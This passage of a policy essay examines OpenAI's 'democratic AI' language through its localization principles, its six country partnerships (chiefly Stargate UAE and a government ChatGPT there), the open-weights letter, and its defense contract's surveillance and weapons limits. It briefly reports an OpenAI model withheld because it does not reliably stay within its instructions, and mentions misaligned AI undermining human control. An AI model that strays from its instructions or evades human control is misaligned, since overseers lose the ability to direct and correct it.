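OpenAI published principles for its country partnerships in September 2025 and principles for localization, the adaptation of its models to a particular country, in February 2026. The localization principles put limits on governments. They are based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, and some apply wherever the models run. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used for manipulating people or "eroding participation in civic processes".

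For products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also promised that localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT will tell the user in that answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It will also identify anything added.

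If someone in a country that bans criticism of its ruler asked about a corruption case in the ruler's family, ChatGPT might leave out the allegations under these principles. But it would have to tell the user that it had removed something because of local law, so the user could look elsewhere. This is better than presenting the official account as the whole story, as R1 did with natural disasters in China, but the answer is still less balanced than one that includes the allegations. In such a case, OpenAI cannot keep both its promise to obey local law and its promise to preserve the balance of facts, and the notice is a compromise between them.

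As worded, the promises about balance and notices cover what OpenAI provides to consumers. It is unclear whether they also cover a version made for a government's own use.

### Six partnerships

The table compares six of the partnerships. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, scores countries on political rights and civil liberties and sorts them into Free, Partly Free and Not Free.

| Country | Announced | Capacity or service | Latest position | Freedom House, 2025 |
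|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | May 2025 | 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with 200 megawatts due in 2026; ChatGPT "nationwide" | **Changed.** First phase continuing in September 2026; later phases likely to move to several sites | Not Free |
| Norway | July 2025 | 230-megawatt data center | Plan as announced in July 2025 | Free |
| United Kingdom | September 2025 | Up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026, possibly 31,000 later | OpenAI exploring the first order, September 2025 | Free |
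| Estonia | February 2026 | Localized ChatGPT for students | Pilot under way, February 2026 | Free |
| India | February 2026 | 100 megawatts, possibly growing to 1 gigawatt; business adoption and training | Launched February 2026 | Partly Free |
| Chile | November 2026 | AI in public administration, training for civil servants, help for start-ups | Memorandum signed, November 2026 | Free |

OpenAI's commitments vary by partnership. In Britain, OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of the first chips, which is weaker than agreeing to buy. The British company Nscale would supply the capacity, and OpenAI's models would run on it for uses that need local computing, such as public services, finance and national security. In Norway, Nscale and the industrial group Aker would give priority to Norwegian start-ups and researchers, and OpenAI said surplus capacity would go to users in Britain, the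 Nordic countries and northern Europe.

India offers the most users of any partner. When OpenAI (2026) launched its program there with the Tata Group, an Indian conglomerate, it reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in the country and called India "the world's largest democracy". Estonia's project, a version of ChatGPT that follows the national curriculum, is small but is the clearest example of harmless localization.

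Chile is the newest partner. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with the country's science ministry to help civil servants use AI and to support local start-ups. The partnership is more about using American AI than building infrastructure for it. The Commerce Department supports it through the export program that grew out of Trump's July 2025 order, now called the American SI Exports Program. OpenAI promised in its 2025 offer to coordinate with Washington, and it now has a formal role in this program as an "anchor partner".

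OpenAI also shares its most sensitive tools with a different group of countries. In 2026 it set up partnerships that give trusted users access to its cyber capabilities for defense. It named Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and bodies of the European Union as partners, and described a similar relationship with Britain. All of these countries are democracies, and the UAE is not on the list. OpenAI may have chosen them because they are American allies rather than because they are democracies, but in this program, at least, its choice of partners is consistent with its language about democratic AI.

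### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates, which has the lowest rating in the table, was the first to get a Stargate. On 22 May 2025, a week after Trump visited the Gulf, OpenAI announced a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati AI company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI called the agreement the first partnership under an initiative "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships" and thanked Trump for making the deal possible.

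In return, the UAE would invest in Stargate's American sites. Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project* described this as a dollar-for-dollar match. The UAE would also become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". OpenAI said this meant giving people across the country the ability to use its technology, but did not promise them free subscriptions. OpenAI said the cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area that holds up to half the world's population.

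The UAE offers American developers abundant energy, rapid construction and good connections to the Middle East and the Global South, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Rod Solaimani, who runs OpenAI's policy work in the region, told the Emirati state news agency that talks with officials began in 2023 and focused on whether there would be enough chips and energy, and on which countries had the "vision and capabilities" to use AI for their people (WAM, *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). Those talks began before Altman published his op-ed on democratic AI, so OpenAI already had a relationship with the UAE when it adopted that language.

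#### G42 and the American conditions

G42 is closely tied to the UAE's ruling family, which is OpenAI's landlord, customer and shareholder. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also leads its largest sovereign wealth fund, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). G42 backs MGX, the fund that invested in Stargate in January 2025. MGX also bought OpenAI shares that October in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion.

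The American government set its own conditions for the UAE. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, and in exchange it got access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

The deal would have been much harder to make under the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department had begun to rescind nine days before the announcement. The rule put the UAE in its second tier, where chip imports were capped, and gave it a basic allowance of about 50,000 H100s. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi could power around 140,000 of them, nearly three times the allowance. The full gigawatt could power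 about 14 times the allowance. The rule had ways around the cap, but Washington would have had to approve a very large exception. Without the rule, American officials could allow the exports through individual licenses and a direct bargain with the UAE's rulers.

#### War and construction

The cluster is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles. Zanon (2026) wrote in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that at full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

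War changed the plan after the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

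In September, people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was now likely to spread the campus across several locations. Officials were considering air defenses and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The sources expected the first phase to continue with some extra protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

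The best account of the construction comes from Khazna Data Centers, the company doing it. In August, Khazna's Greg Jasmin told Khaleej Times (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026) that two 100-megawatt buildings had been enclosed within about a year of the announcement, and that Khazna would hand over capacity before the end of 2026. Jasmin was speaking partly to reassure customers, and he admitted that "everybody was concerned". His details are specific enough to believe, but an enclosed building still needs more work before it can house a working cluster.

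The episode also exposes a gap in OpenAI's security principles. They cover insiders, hackers and supply chains and promise physical security, but the main threat to this site turned out to be missiles. A country may be attractive for its cheap energy and close ties to the American military, but those ties can also make it a target.

#### The government as a customer

OpenAI's business in the UAE now goes well beyond the data center. On 2 November 2026 Altman met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, and the two sides announced a series of agreements on government, energy, investment and education, as The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reported. The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* gave the details:

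- The Abu Dhabi government will convert selected regulations into a form that AI systems can read, to help officials with routine checks on permits and certificates.
- The state oil company, ADNOC, will use OpenAI's models on computing infrastructure in the UAE.
- Mubadala, a sovereign investor, will use AI to analyze investments.
- OpenAI and Inception42, a G42 company, signed a five-year agreement to expand the use of AI in government, business and education.

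Abu Dhabi described the first project as a step toward the world's first fully "AI-native" government. So far there is one pilot, meant to speed up food import permits. Officials make the final decisions, and each AI assessment links to the regulation behind it, which is a sensible safeguard. The larger ambition is easier to object to than faster food permits. Ellison has said that the finished cluster will be able to connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced models.

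#### A ChatGPT for the monarchy

In February 2026, on the day OpenAI published its localization principles, Semafor's Albergotti reported that the company was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. OpenAI officials told him it was for the government's use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might come with content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's".

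OpenAI would make the changes through post-training, which adjusts an already trained model's behavior without retraining it from scratch. It would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE and would tell users when a request conflicted with Emirati law.

The claim about a political line rests on one anonymous person's account of what the client wanted, and the details were still unsettled, so it is not evidence that OpenAI agreed. If OpenAI did agree, the model would have a built-in official slant, the fault that critics of DeepSeek found in R1. OpenAI could reply that only officials would use the Emirati version, whereas DeepSeek offers its models to everyone, but officials would still pass the slant on if they used the model to write school materials or answer the public's questions.

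### The UAE and OpenAI's own definition

The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, whose rulers choose the president from among themselves. It has no political parties, and the rulers appoint half of its 40-member advisory assembly. Insulting the state or its leaders is a crime. Ahmed Mansoor, the country's best-known human rights activist, went to prison in 2017, a year after researchers showed that someone had tried to put spyware on his iPhone.

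None of this determines whether AI in the UAE is democratic by OpenAI's definition, because the company's three principles don't mention elections. The UAE meets the free-market principle most easily, since it has one of the most open economies in the Middle East. Its AI industry is less open, because the national security adviser controls the leading company and state-owned firms are among the biggest customers.

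Users can direct AI as they see fit for most of what people do with ChatGPT, such as writing, coding and studying. This freedom does not extend to politics, where the law forbids activities that a user in Norway could freely ask for help with.

The UAE fits worst with the third principle, which opposes governments that use AI to amass power and control their citizens. No published evidence shows that the government has used OpenAI's models this way, and the localization principles forbid it, but enforcing them would be difficult. When OpenAI banned accounts that were designing surveillance tools for Chinese agencies, it could read the conversations and had little to lose. In Abu Dhabi, it has offered the government private use of its own data on local infrastructure. If OpenAI did discover an abuse, it would have to confront a client that is also an investor and has a five-year contract with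 it.

OpenAI based its case against DeepSeek partly on that company's alleged ties to the Chinese state, which makes the comparison with G42 more awkward. G42's ties to its government are better documented, since the man who controls the company also runs national security policy. G42 does not own OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's access controls are meant to keep it that way, so the risk of tampering is lower. But if state control of a company makes its AI authoritarian, OpenAI needs to explain why that test doesn't apply to its partner.

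In its 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI wrote that accountable democratic institutions, not "regimes unaccountable to their populations", should decide how governments use AI, but in the UAE the regime makes those decisions.

### The argument over the Chinese alternative

The best defense of the partnership is that the UAE was going to build AI infrastructure anyway. It must have had ties to China's AI industry before 2025, since it agreed to cut them. If the United States had refused, Emirati leaders could have turned to Chinese chips and models. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also defended the program, arguing that it would help smaller countries determine their own future in AI, since most cannot afford to build their own competitors. "Infrastructure is destiny," he said, repeating Altman's line from the op-ed.

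Countries that get American chips accept more oversight than China would ask for. The United States can attach conditions to an export license, and because AI chips go out of date within a few years, a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep the US government satisfied. OpenAI can also withhold its newest models.

The defense depends on how good the Chinese alternative was, and in 2025 that alternative was probably poor. China's own developers were short of advanced chips, so it would have struggled to supply a gigawatt of them to Abu Dhabi. That gave American negotiators a strong position, which they used to get investment and a break with China. The Reuters account mentions no condition about how the UAE treats its people. This kind of oversight can stop chips from reaching Beijing, but it is not designed to detect whether a ministry in Abu Dhabi uses them to track dissidents.

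Critics of the wider program objected to its idea of democracy. One person The Christian Science Monitor interviewed after the launch doubted that OpenAI was "thinking about mass participation at the level of design, or coding, or decision-making". The Internet Governance Project had earlier charged that democratic alignment just means buying OpenAI's product, and the UAE is the strongest example of this among the partners. The country got the first Stargate outside the United States after satisfying Washington on China and investment, without any political reform.

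The charge that the deal entrenches the UAE's rulers is plausible but unproven. A data center does not keep a monarchy in power, and the government was secure without one. AI might, however, reduce how much cooperation a ruler needs. If software can do the work of many officials and analysts, fewer people can refuse an order or leak it. OpenAI's published projects in Abu Dhabi are far from replacing officials on that scale, but the government says it aims to put AI at the center of its administration.

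The commercial motive is easier to show. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking a new funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors when Altman signed the November agreements. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported that regional funds were discussing a round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI may still believe its stated reasons, but it needed capital, energy and customers, and the UAE had all three, so the partnership would have made sense without any appeal to democracy.

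OpenAI could defend the deal more honestly by dropping the word "democratic". Keeping a rich and ambitious state out of China's technological orbit is a reasonable goal, and the United States has long worked with monarchies for similar reasons. That argument would justify an American-aligned network that includes both democracies and non-democracies. It would also give OpenAI less reason to assume that a partner will use AI well because it bought the technology from an American company.

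## Does the danger lie in foreign autocracies or in concentrated control?

OpenAI has used the word "democratic" against two different dangers. One is that a hostile government, chiefly China's, will have the most capable AI. The other is that a single company or state, possibly an American one, will control AI. Both worries are reasonable, but a policy that reduces one danger can increase the other. The UAE partnership, for example, may help keep a rich country from aligning with China, but it does little to spread control of AI.

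### Two reasons to release a model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019, saying it wanted to avoid concentrating AI in a few hands. The Standard reported that Altman also admitted Chinese models like DeepSeek's had influenced the decision, and said that without the release the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models".

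If the problem is that too few companies control AI, DeepSeek had already eased it that January by releasing R1, which it could not take back. A world that relied on free Chinese models would have other problems, including the pro-government slant that researchers found in R1, but no single company would control its AI. Altman's remark only makes sense as a worry about whose models people use. He could reply that developers would depend on Chinese companies for the next version, but people who build on gpt-oss depend on OpenAI in the same way.

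OpenAI also kept its strongest models closed, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) pointed out a year later. There is a good safety reason for this, since nobody can recall a model's weights after releasing them. But it means the release did little to spread control of the most advanced AI, and did more for the competition with China. The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* described open weights as the form of AI that "actually travels to allied developers and governments".

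### Did OpenAI sign the open-weights letter?

In July 2026 the US government had to decide how to respond to a much stronger Chinese model. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 75 percent more than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reported that Moonshot denied an accusation that it had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

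OpenAI was cautious at first. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and that open source was part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework. OpenAI had not explained how this would work. The next day Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", but did not oppose a ban outright.

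On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. OpenAI signed it, though not among the first, and press reports conflict on whether it did. On the day of publication, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* counted 25 signatories and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. The outlet's later article on Altman still described OpenAI as absent, which was out of date by then. The signatory list published with the letter, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Reports still differ on when OpenAI signed. Business Insider reported that it had signed by that Friday evening, according to News Anyway, while Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) said it joined over the weekend.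 By 3 August more than 270 companies and organizations had signed.

The letter is mainly about concentrated control and does not mention China. The signatories wrote that competition spreads the gains of AI and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They defended distillation as a common technique but condemned "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". This distinction allowed OpenAI to sign five months after complaining to Congress about DeepSeek.

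OpenAI's signature is still strange, because its main products are closed models of the kind the letter warns against relying on. Forlini suspected commercial motives on all sides and suggested that OpenAI may have been worried about federal officials deciding which models companies could offer. Brockman told her that OpenAI had to work "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. That was shortly after the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market. If Forlini is right, OpenAI was worried that summer about power concentrated in the US government.

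### Amodei's position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that a ban would not address his most serious concerns. Barring legitimate American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists and criminals, because they are unlikely to be such businesses. It would also do nothing about a model that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

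Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. This is very close to Altman's argument in 2024, but Amodei drew stricter conclusions. He wanted to ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling and industrial-scale distillation. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to deal with misuse and misaligned models. He thought the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate on preventing AI-designed biological weapons because they would endanger it too.

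Amodei argued that China cannot make enough of its own chips to build stronger models than the United States. Altman doubts that restricting hardware is enough. According to Huxiu's condensed Chinese version, *Sam Altman专访* (2026), he told Politico in an October interview that a developer can train a model in one country and send the weights to another over a network. He also wanted the United States to lead without Americans being the only ones to benefit.

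The point about networks is correct, but the developer still needs chips somewhere to train the model. This is a reason to extend the controls to Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, and a weak reason to relax them. Amodei's proposal would also allow the benefits to be shared, because a ban on selling chips to China would not stop anyone from selling them to India.

On open weights, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that broad access would necessarily help defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. The signatories' example was cybersecurity, where a company can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it. Both sides could therefore be right about their own examples. Amodei proposed testing models before release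 to find out, which is better than assuming one answer for every kind of danger.

Neither company is a neutral judge. OpenAI benefits when other countries want American models, and Anthropic benefits when customers and officials value caution.

### A new kind of authoritarianism

In August 2026 Altman began using the language of his 2024 op-ed to describe concentrated control. News Anyway reported that on the *Relentless* podcast he asked whether the world was heading for "AI authoritarianism or liberty" and warned of "a weird power concentration and kind of a new authoritarianism". The authoritarians in the op-ed were foreign governments and movements, but in his new usage a single company could also be one.

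SiliconANGLE reported that he told the podcaster David Senra he was worried that AI might escape human control, but also that fear of this would lead people to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety" and leave a few companies in charge. In 2023, when Altman was asking for licenses, Gary Marcus warned the Senate that this could happen.

But Altman went too far when he told *Relentless* that every trade of liberty for safety had been "a long-term net loss". Driving licenses and food inspections restrict freedom, but few people would want to abolish them. OpenAI itself makes this kind of trade by giving its most sensitive cyber tools only to trusted users.

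Fear could leave one company in control, but so could a large enough lead over its competitors. Altman blames concentrated control on people who want more caution, and says less about the effects of winning.

He made his sharpest comments in the October interview with Politico. According to a wire report carried by NDTV, he said, "We believe that the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. He rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it" and decide how to distribute the benefits, calling this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". He was willing to tolerate harms including scams, misuse and major hacks. He did not accept the most extreme risks, including a serious loss of control, according to Free Press Journal's *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits*.

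Altman was asked about his differences with Anthropic, but he attributed the single-lab view only to "people", and Amodei didn't propose it in July. The mandatory testing Amodei did propose would apply to every company with a sufficiently capable model and leave several of them free to compete. Anthropic replied to the interview that its proposals cover only frontier models, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI*. Anthropic also pointed to Amodei's earlier argument that the rules should slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

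According to Huxiu, Altman's position was that governments should test and restrict frontier models but not license models a generation or two behind them. This is much closer to Amodei's position than his remark about "a lot of daylight" between the companies suggests. The remaining differences are mostly about how strict to be. Axios reported that in July OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that lacked the independent tests every six months, public reports and civil penalties in the version Anthropic supported.

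### The defense agreement

If no company should control AI alone, someone else has to make the most important decisions, and Altman thinks it should be elected governments. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reported that in late July he wanted governments to hold the tools for slowing AI development and decide whether to use them, so that democratic processes would govern both. OpenAI's third principle, on government use of AI, is meant to limit what a government does with that authority. An agreement with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how the principle works in the United States.

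OpenAI's policies explicitly banned military and warfare uses until 2024, according to Goldman (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Department of War's terms because it objected to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and faced being labeled a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then agreed to deploy its models in classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system.

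The contract wording that OpenAI published is narrower than the red lines. The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department decided that a weapon no longer needed human control, this clause would not stop it from using the models to direct that weapon. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies, even if they change. But most of the published wording refers only to "applicable" law or to department policy in general, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's assurance.

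OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI controls, and its security-cleared engineers and researchers stay involved. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. Cloud-only deployment does make this use much harder, since an enemy can jam a weapon's connection to a data center, but a weapon that stays connected could still use the model.

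#### Limits on surveillance

The original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI published it on 28 February and said it was "confident" that mass surveillance of Americans could not happen. Two days later it announced stronger terms, which prohibit the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

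The change is an improvement, because location records and browsing histories are for sale and an agency that buys them may not need a warrant. The change also suggests that the first version was less secure than OpenAI had claimed. The new wording still covers only intentional surveillance, so it is less clear what happens when the department collects information about Americans while watching someone else.

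The surveillance clause gives foreigners no comparable protection. OpenAI counts Norway as a democratic partner, but nothing in the clause prevents the department from using OpenAI's models to monitor a Norwegian who uses ChatGPT. The third principle, as OpenAI first worded it, also opposed governments that use AI to threaten or coerce other states, and armed forces exist partly to threaten adversaries. OpenAI could reasonably reply that deterring an attack is different from coercion, but the published terms don't make that distinction.

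#### Who has the last word?

Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that OpenAI had accepted the same compromise "that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Both accounts could be true, because a contract can have better technical controls than an older one and still contain legal terms that Anthropic would not accept. Both come from parties to the deal, and only people with clearances can see how the department uses the models.

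Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that Altman also limited his deference by promising that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it "violates the Constitution". This is a good promise, but it means that OpenAI reserves the right to refuse an elected government when it thinks the government is violating people's basic rights, as Anthropic had just done. The companies disagreed more about which terms justified a refusal than about whether a company may ever refuse.

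OpenAI treated its rival Anthropic better than competition required. It told the government that it should not label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every lab the same terms. Altman called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". He was right to worry, because a government that can punish one developer for refusing to help with surveillance can pressure any developer to drop its red lines.

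Competition between companies normally limits their power, but here it also weakened a limit on the government. Anthropic's refusal mattered less because OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, which offered similar models, both agreed to the department's terms, so the government could do without Anthropic. A company's red lines protect the public only if the other companies have similar ones or the law requires them.

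The episode also shows why American control is different from control by the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic publicly refused the Defense Department and said it would challenge any designation in court. A Chinese company would find it very difficult to defy the People's Liberation Army that way. OpenAI therefore has good reason to prefer an American lead, but the difference depends on courts and companies that can refuse the government, which a lead in AI does not guarantee.

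### Can one policy reduce both dangers?

A larger American lead would make it harder for China to use AI to coerce other countries, but it would also lengthen the period when only American companies have the most capable AI. If the eight-month gap that CAISI estimated in April 2026 held, anyone could download a Chinese model with the same abilities about eight months after American models gained them. If chip controls stretched the gap to two years, people outside a few American companies would have to wait that long to get those abilities in a model that nobody could withdraw from them.

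People could still pay to use the American models in the meantime, but the companies would decide the price, the restrictions and who could have an account. The US government could also order them to cut people off, as it did with Anthropic's foreign users in June. An American lead gives more power to that government, which has authority over all the American companies, but it does not put any one company in control, because several compete at the frontier.

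Releasing stronger open-weight models would reduce the power of American companies and officials to decide who can use AI. But Chinese developers and the Chinese army could download the models too, and it would be harder to stop terrorists from misusing them. Someone who mainly fears concentrated control might accept these risks, while someone who mainly fears China would not.

Banning Chinese open-weight models would be a worse choice than restricting them in power grids and other sensitive systems. A ban would protect American infrastructure from models that Beijing might have tampered with, but it would not slow Chinese military research, and it would remove a free alternative to American products. Restrictions would give most of the protection with far fewer drawbacks.

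OpenAI's decisions about safety can also concentrate control. It has withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own safety tests, which is the right response to a model that does not reliably stay within its instructions. In Huxiu's version of the October interview, Altman said that OpenAI's best internal model was far stronger than any Chinese company's. He can't know exactly what Chinese companies have, but if he is right, the world's most capable AI may be a model that only one American company can use. Even without a public release, outside testers could check that OpenAI is using it safely.

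Legal limits on surveillance would do more for both aims than either a longer lead or a more generous release policy. Congress could turn OpenAI's red lines into law, extend them to every developer and agency, and have judges and inspectors with security clearances enforce them. The United States would lose very little of its lead, because none of these measures would slow model training. Altman would also no longer have to decide, as the head of a private company, which orders from an elected government to refuse.

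## What does a US lead do for safety in OpenAI's account?

In his 2024 op-ed, quoted by Losey, Altman wrote that nobody could build AI that maximizes benefits while minimizing risks "unless we work to make sure the democratic vision for AI prevails". That makes democratic success necessary for reducing risk but not sufficient, since AI could still go badly wrong even if an American lead lasted for decades.

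Altman did not explain why the condition holds. His reasoning about benefits is easy to reconstruct, because he expected authoritarian governments to keep them for themselves, but his reasoning about risks is harder to reconstruct. A US lead might reduce risks in four ways, and OpenAI's writing supports some of these much more than others. In the table, "stated" means OpenAI has written that a lead works this way, and "implied" means the reader has to infer a step.

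| Role of a lead | How it would make AI safer | In OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Setting norms | Other countries adopt the leader's rules and standards | Stated |
| Denying a decisive tool | Authoritarian governments don't get the strongest systems first | Stated as a danger; that the advantage would be decisive is implied |
| Buying time | The leader can hold back a model to test and repair it without falling behind | Absent, though OpenAI makes a related argument about cyber defense |
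| Paying for safety and learning | The leader has the money, chips and strongest models to study | Learning stated for OpenAI itself, payment implied; neither tied to a national lead |

These roles can conflict, because a developer that uses its lead to delay a risky model ends up with a smaller lead over an authoritarian rival. Anyone who relies on both has to decide how much of the lead to use for delay.

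### Setting norms

On 24 October 2024, the White House released a National Security Memorandum on how the government could use AI for security and within what limits. The same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies should keep the lead in AI, guided by values such as freedom, fairness and respect for human rights. It saw an opportunity for the American government and companies to set norms for the safe use of AI in national security, "just like we're leading the development of the technology itself".

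OpenAI described its own procedures as a start. Its policies prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, and two of its teams judged each proposed use against those policies and a set of values. It was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with cyber defense and working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on bioscience.

Safety in this statement concerns how governments use a finished model. OpenAI did not propose norms for how developers should train models or when they should stop. It also tied the US lead more directly to sharing AI's benefits than to reducing its risks.

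Norms set by a leader only work if others adopt them. Altman's op-ed suggested that American products would carry American values abroad. In its 2025 security principles for foreign partnerships, OpenAI wrote that other nations "look to us for guidance and partnership", which would let it set the global standard for AI infrastructure. Both approaches would spread norms to customers and allies but not to China, whose developers would also have to follow any norm meant to prevent loss of control.

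By June 2026 OpenAI was giving a different reason for American influence. Its proposal for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), called the United States "particularly well positioned" to help shape global governance because the US government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise, secure computers and the ability to coordinate with partners. None of these advantages depends on the United States having a better model than China.

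A technical lead probably helps a government set norms, but a country or bloc can also set standards without leading in AI. In its policy agenda, published the next day, OpenAI supported a leading American role in common international standards, and pointed out that it had been the first US company to sign the European Union's code of practice for general AI models. Europe has this influence because companies want to do business in its large market.

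In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs made the reverse argument, that safety helps to produce the lead. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that being ahead technically would matter little if people and governments did not trust the technology enough to adopt it. He described strong safeguards as part of what "lasting American leadership" requires, and thought the United States had to establish credible standards at home before it could lead abroad. If he is right, a government has less reason to fear that regulating its own developers will help China.

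### Denying a decisive tool

OpenAI counts the rise of an authoritarian power as a safety problem. Its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* defined safety as enabling AI's positive impacts "by mitigating the negative ones" and sorted the dangers into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Misuse includes censorship, surveillance and personalized propaganda. Under societal disruption, OpenAI wrote that access to AGI would determine economic success, and that authoritarian regimes might pull ahead of democratic ones "if they harness AGI more effectively".

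The definition is broad enough that someone can truthfully say a US lead is good for safety without claiming that it makes any model more controllable. OpenAI's entry on misaligned AI, which covers systems that undermine human control, does not mention countries. OpenAI warns there that the more power an AI has, the bigger the potential consequences. If so, a US lead in capability means that the systems with the most dangerous potential failures are American.

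The passage on authoritarian regimes is also about using AI well, not just building it first. A government whose companies and offices adopt AI faster could get more economic value from the second-best models than its rival gets from the best ones, and keeping the strongest models American would not prevent this.

OpenAI has not explained why being first would be decisive. In the same account it described the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness", which makes a single winning moment less likely. Dario Amodei was more explicit in July 2026, when he warned that an authoritarian government could gain permanent military superiority.

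Some of OpenAI's stated aims don't require keeping strong AI from rivals. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI argued that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people and critical infrastructure. Democracies need strong AI for that, but rough parity with rivals might be enough to defend a power grid against AI-enabled hackers.

### Buying time

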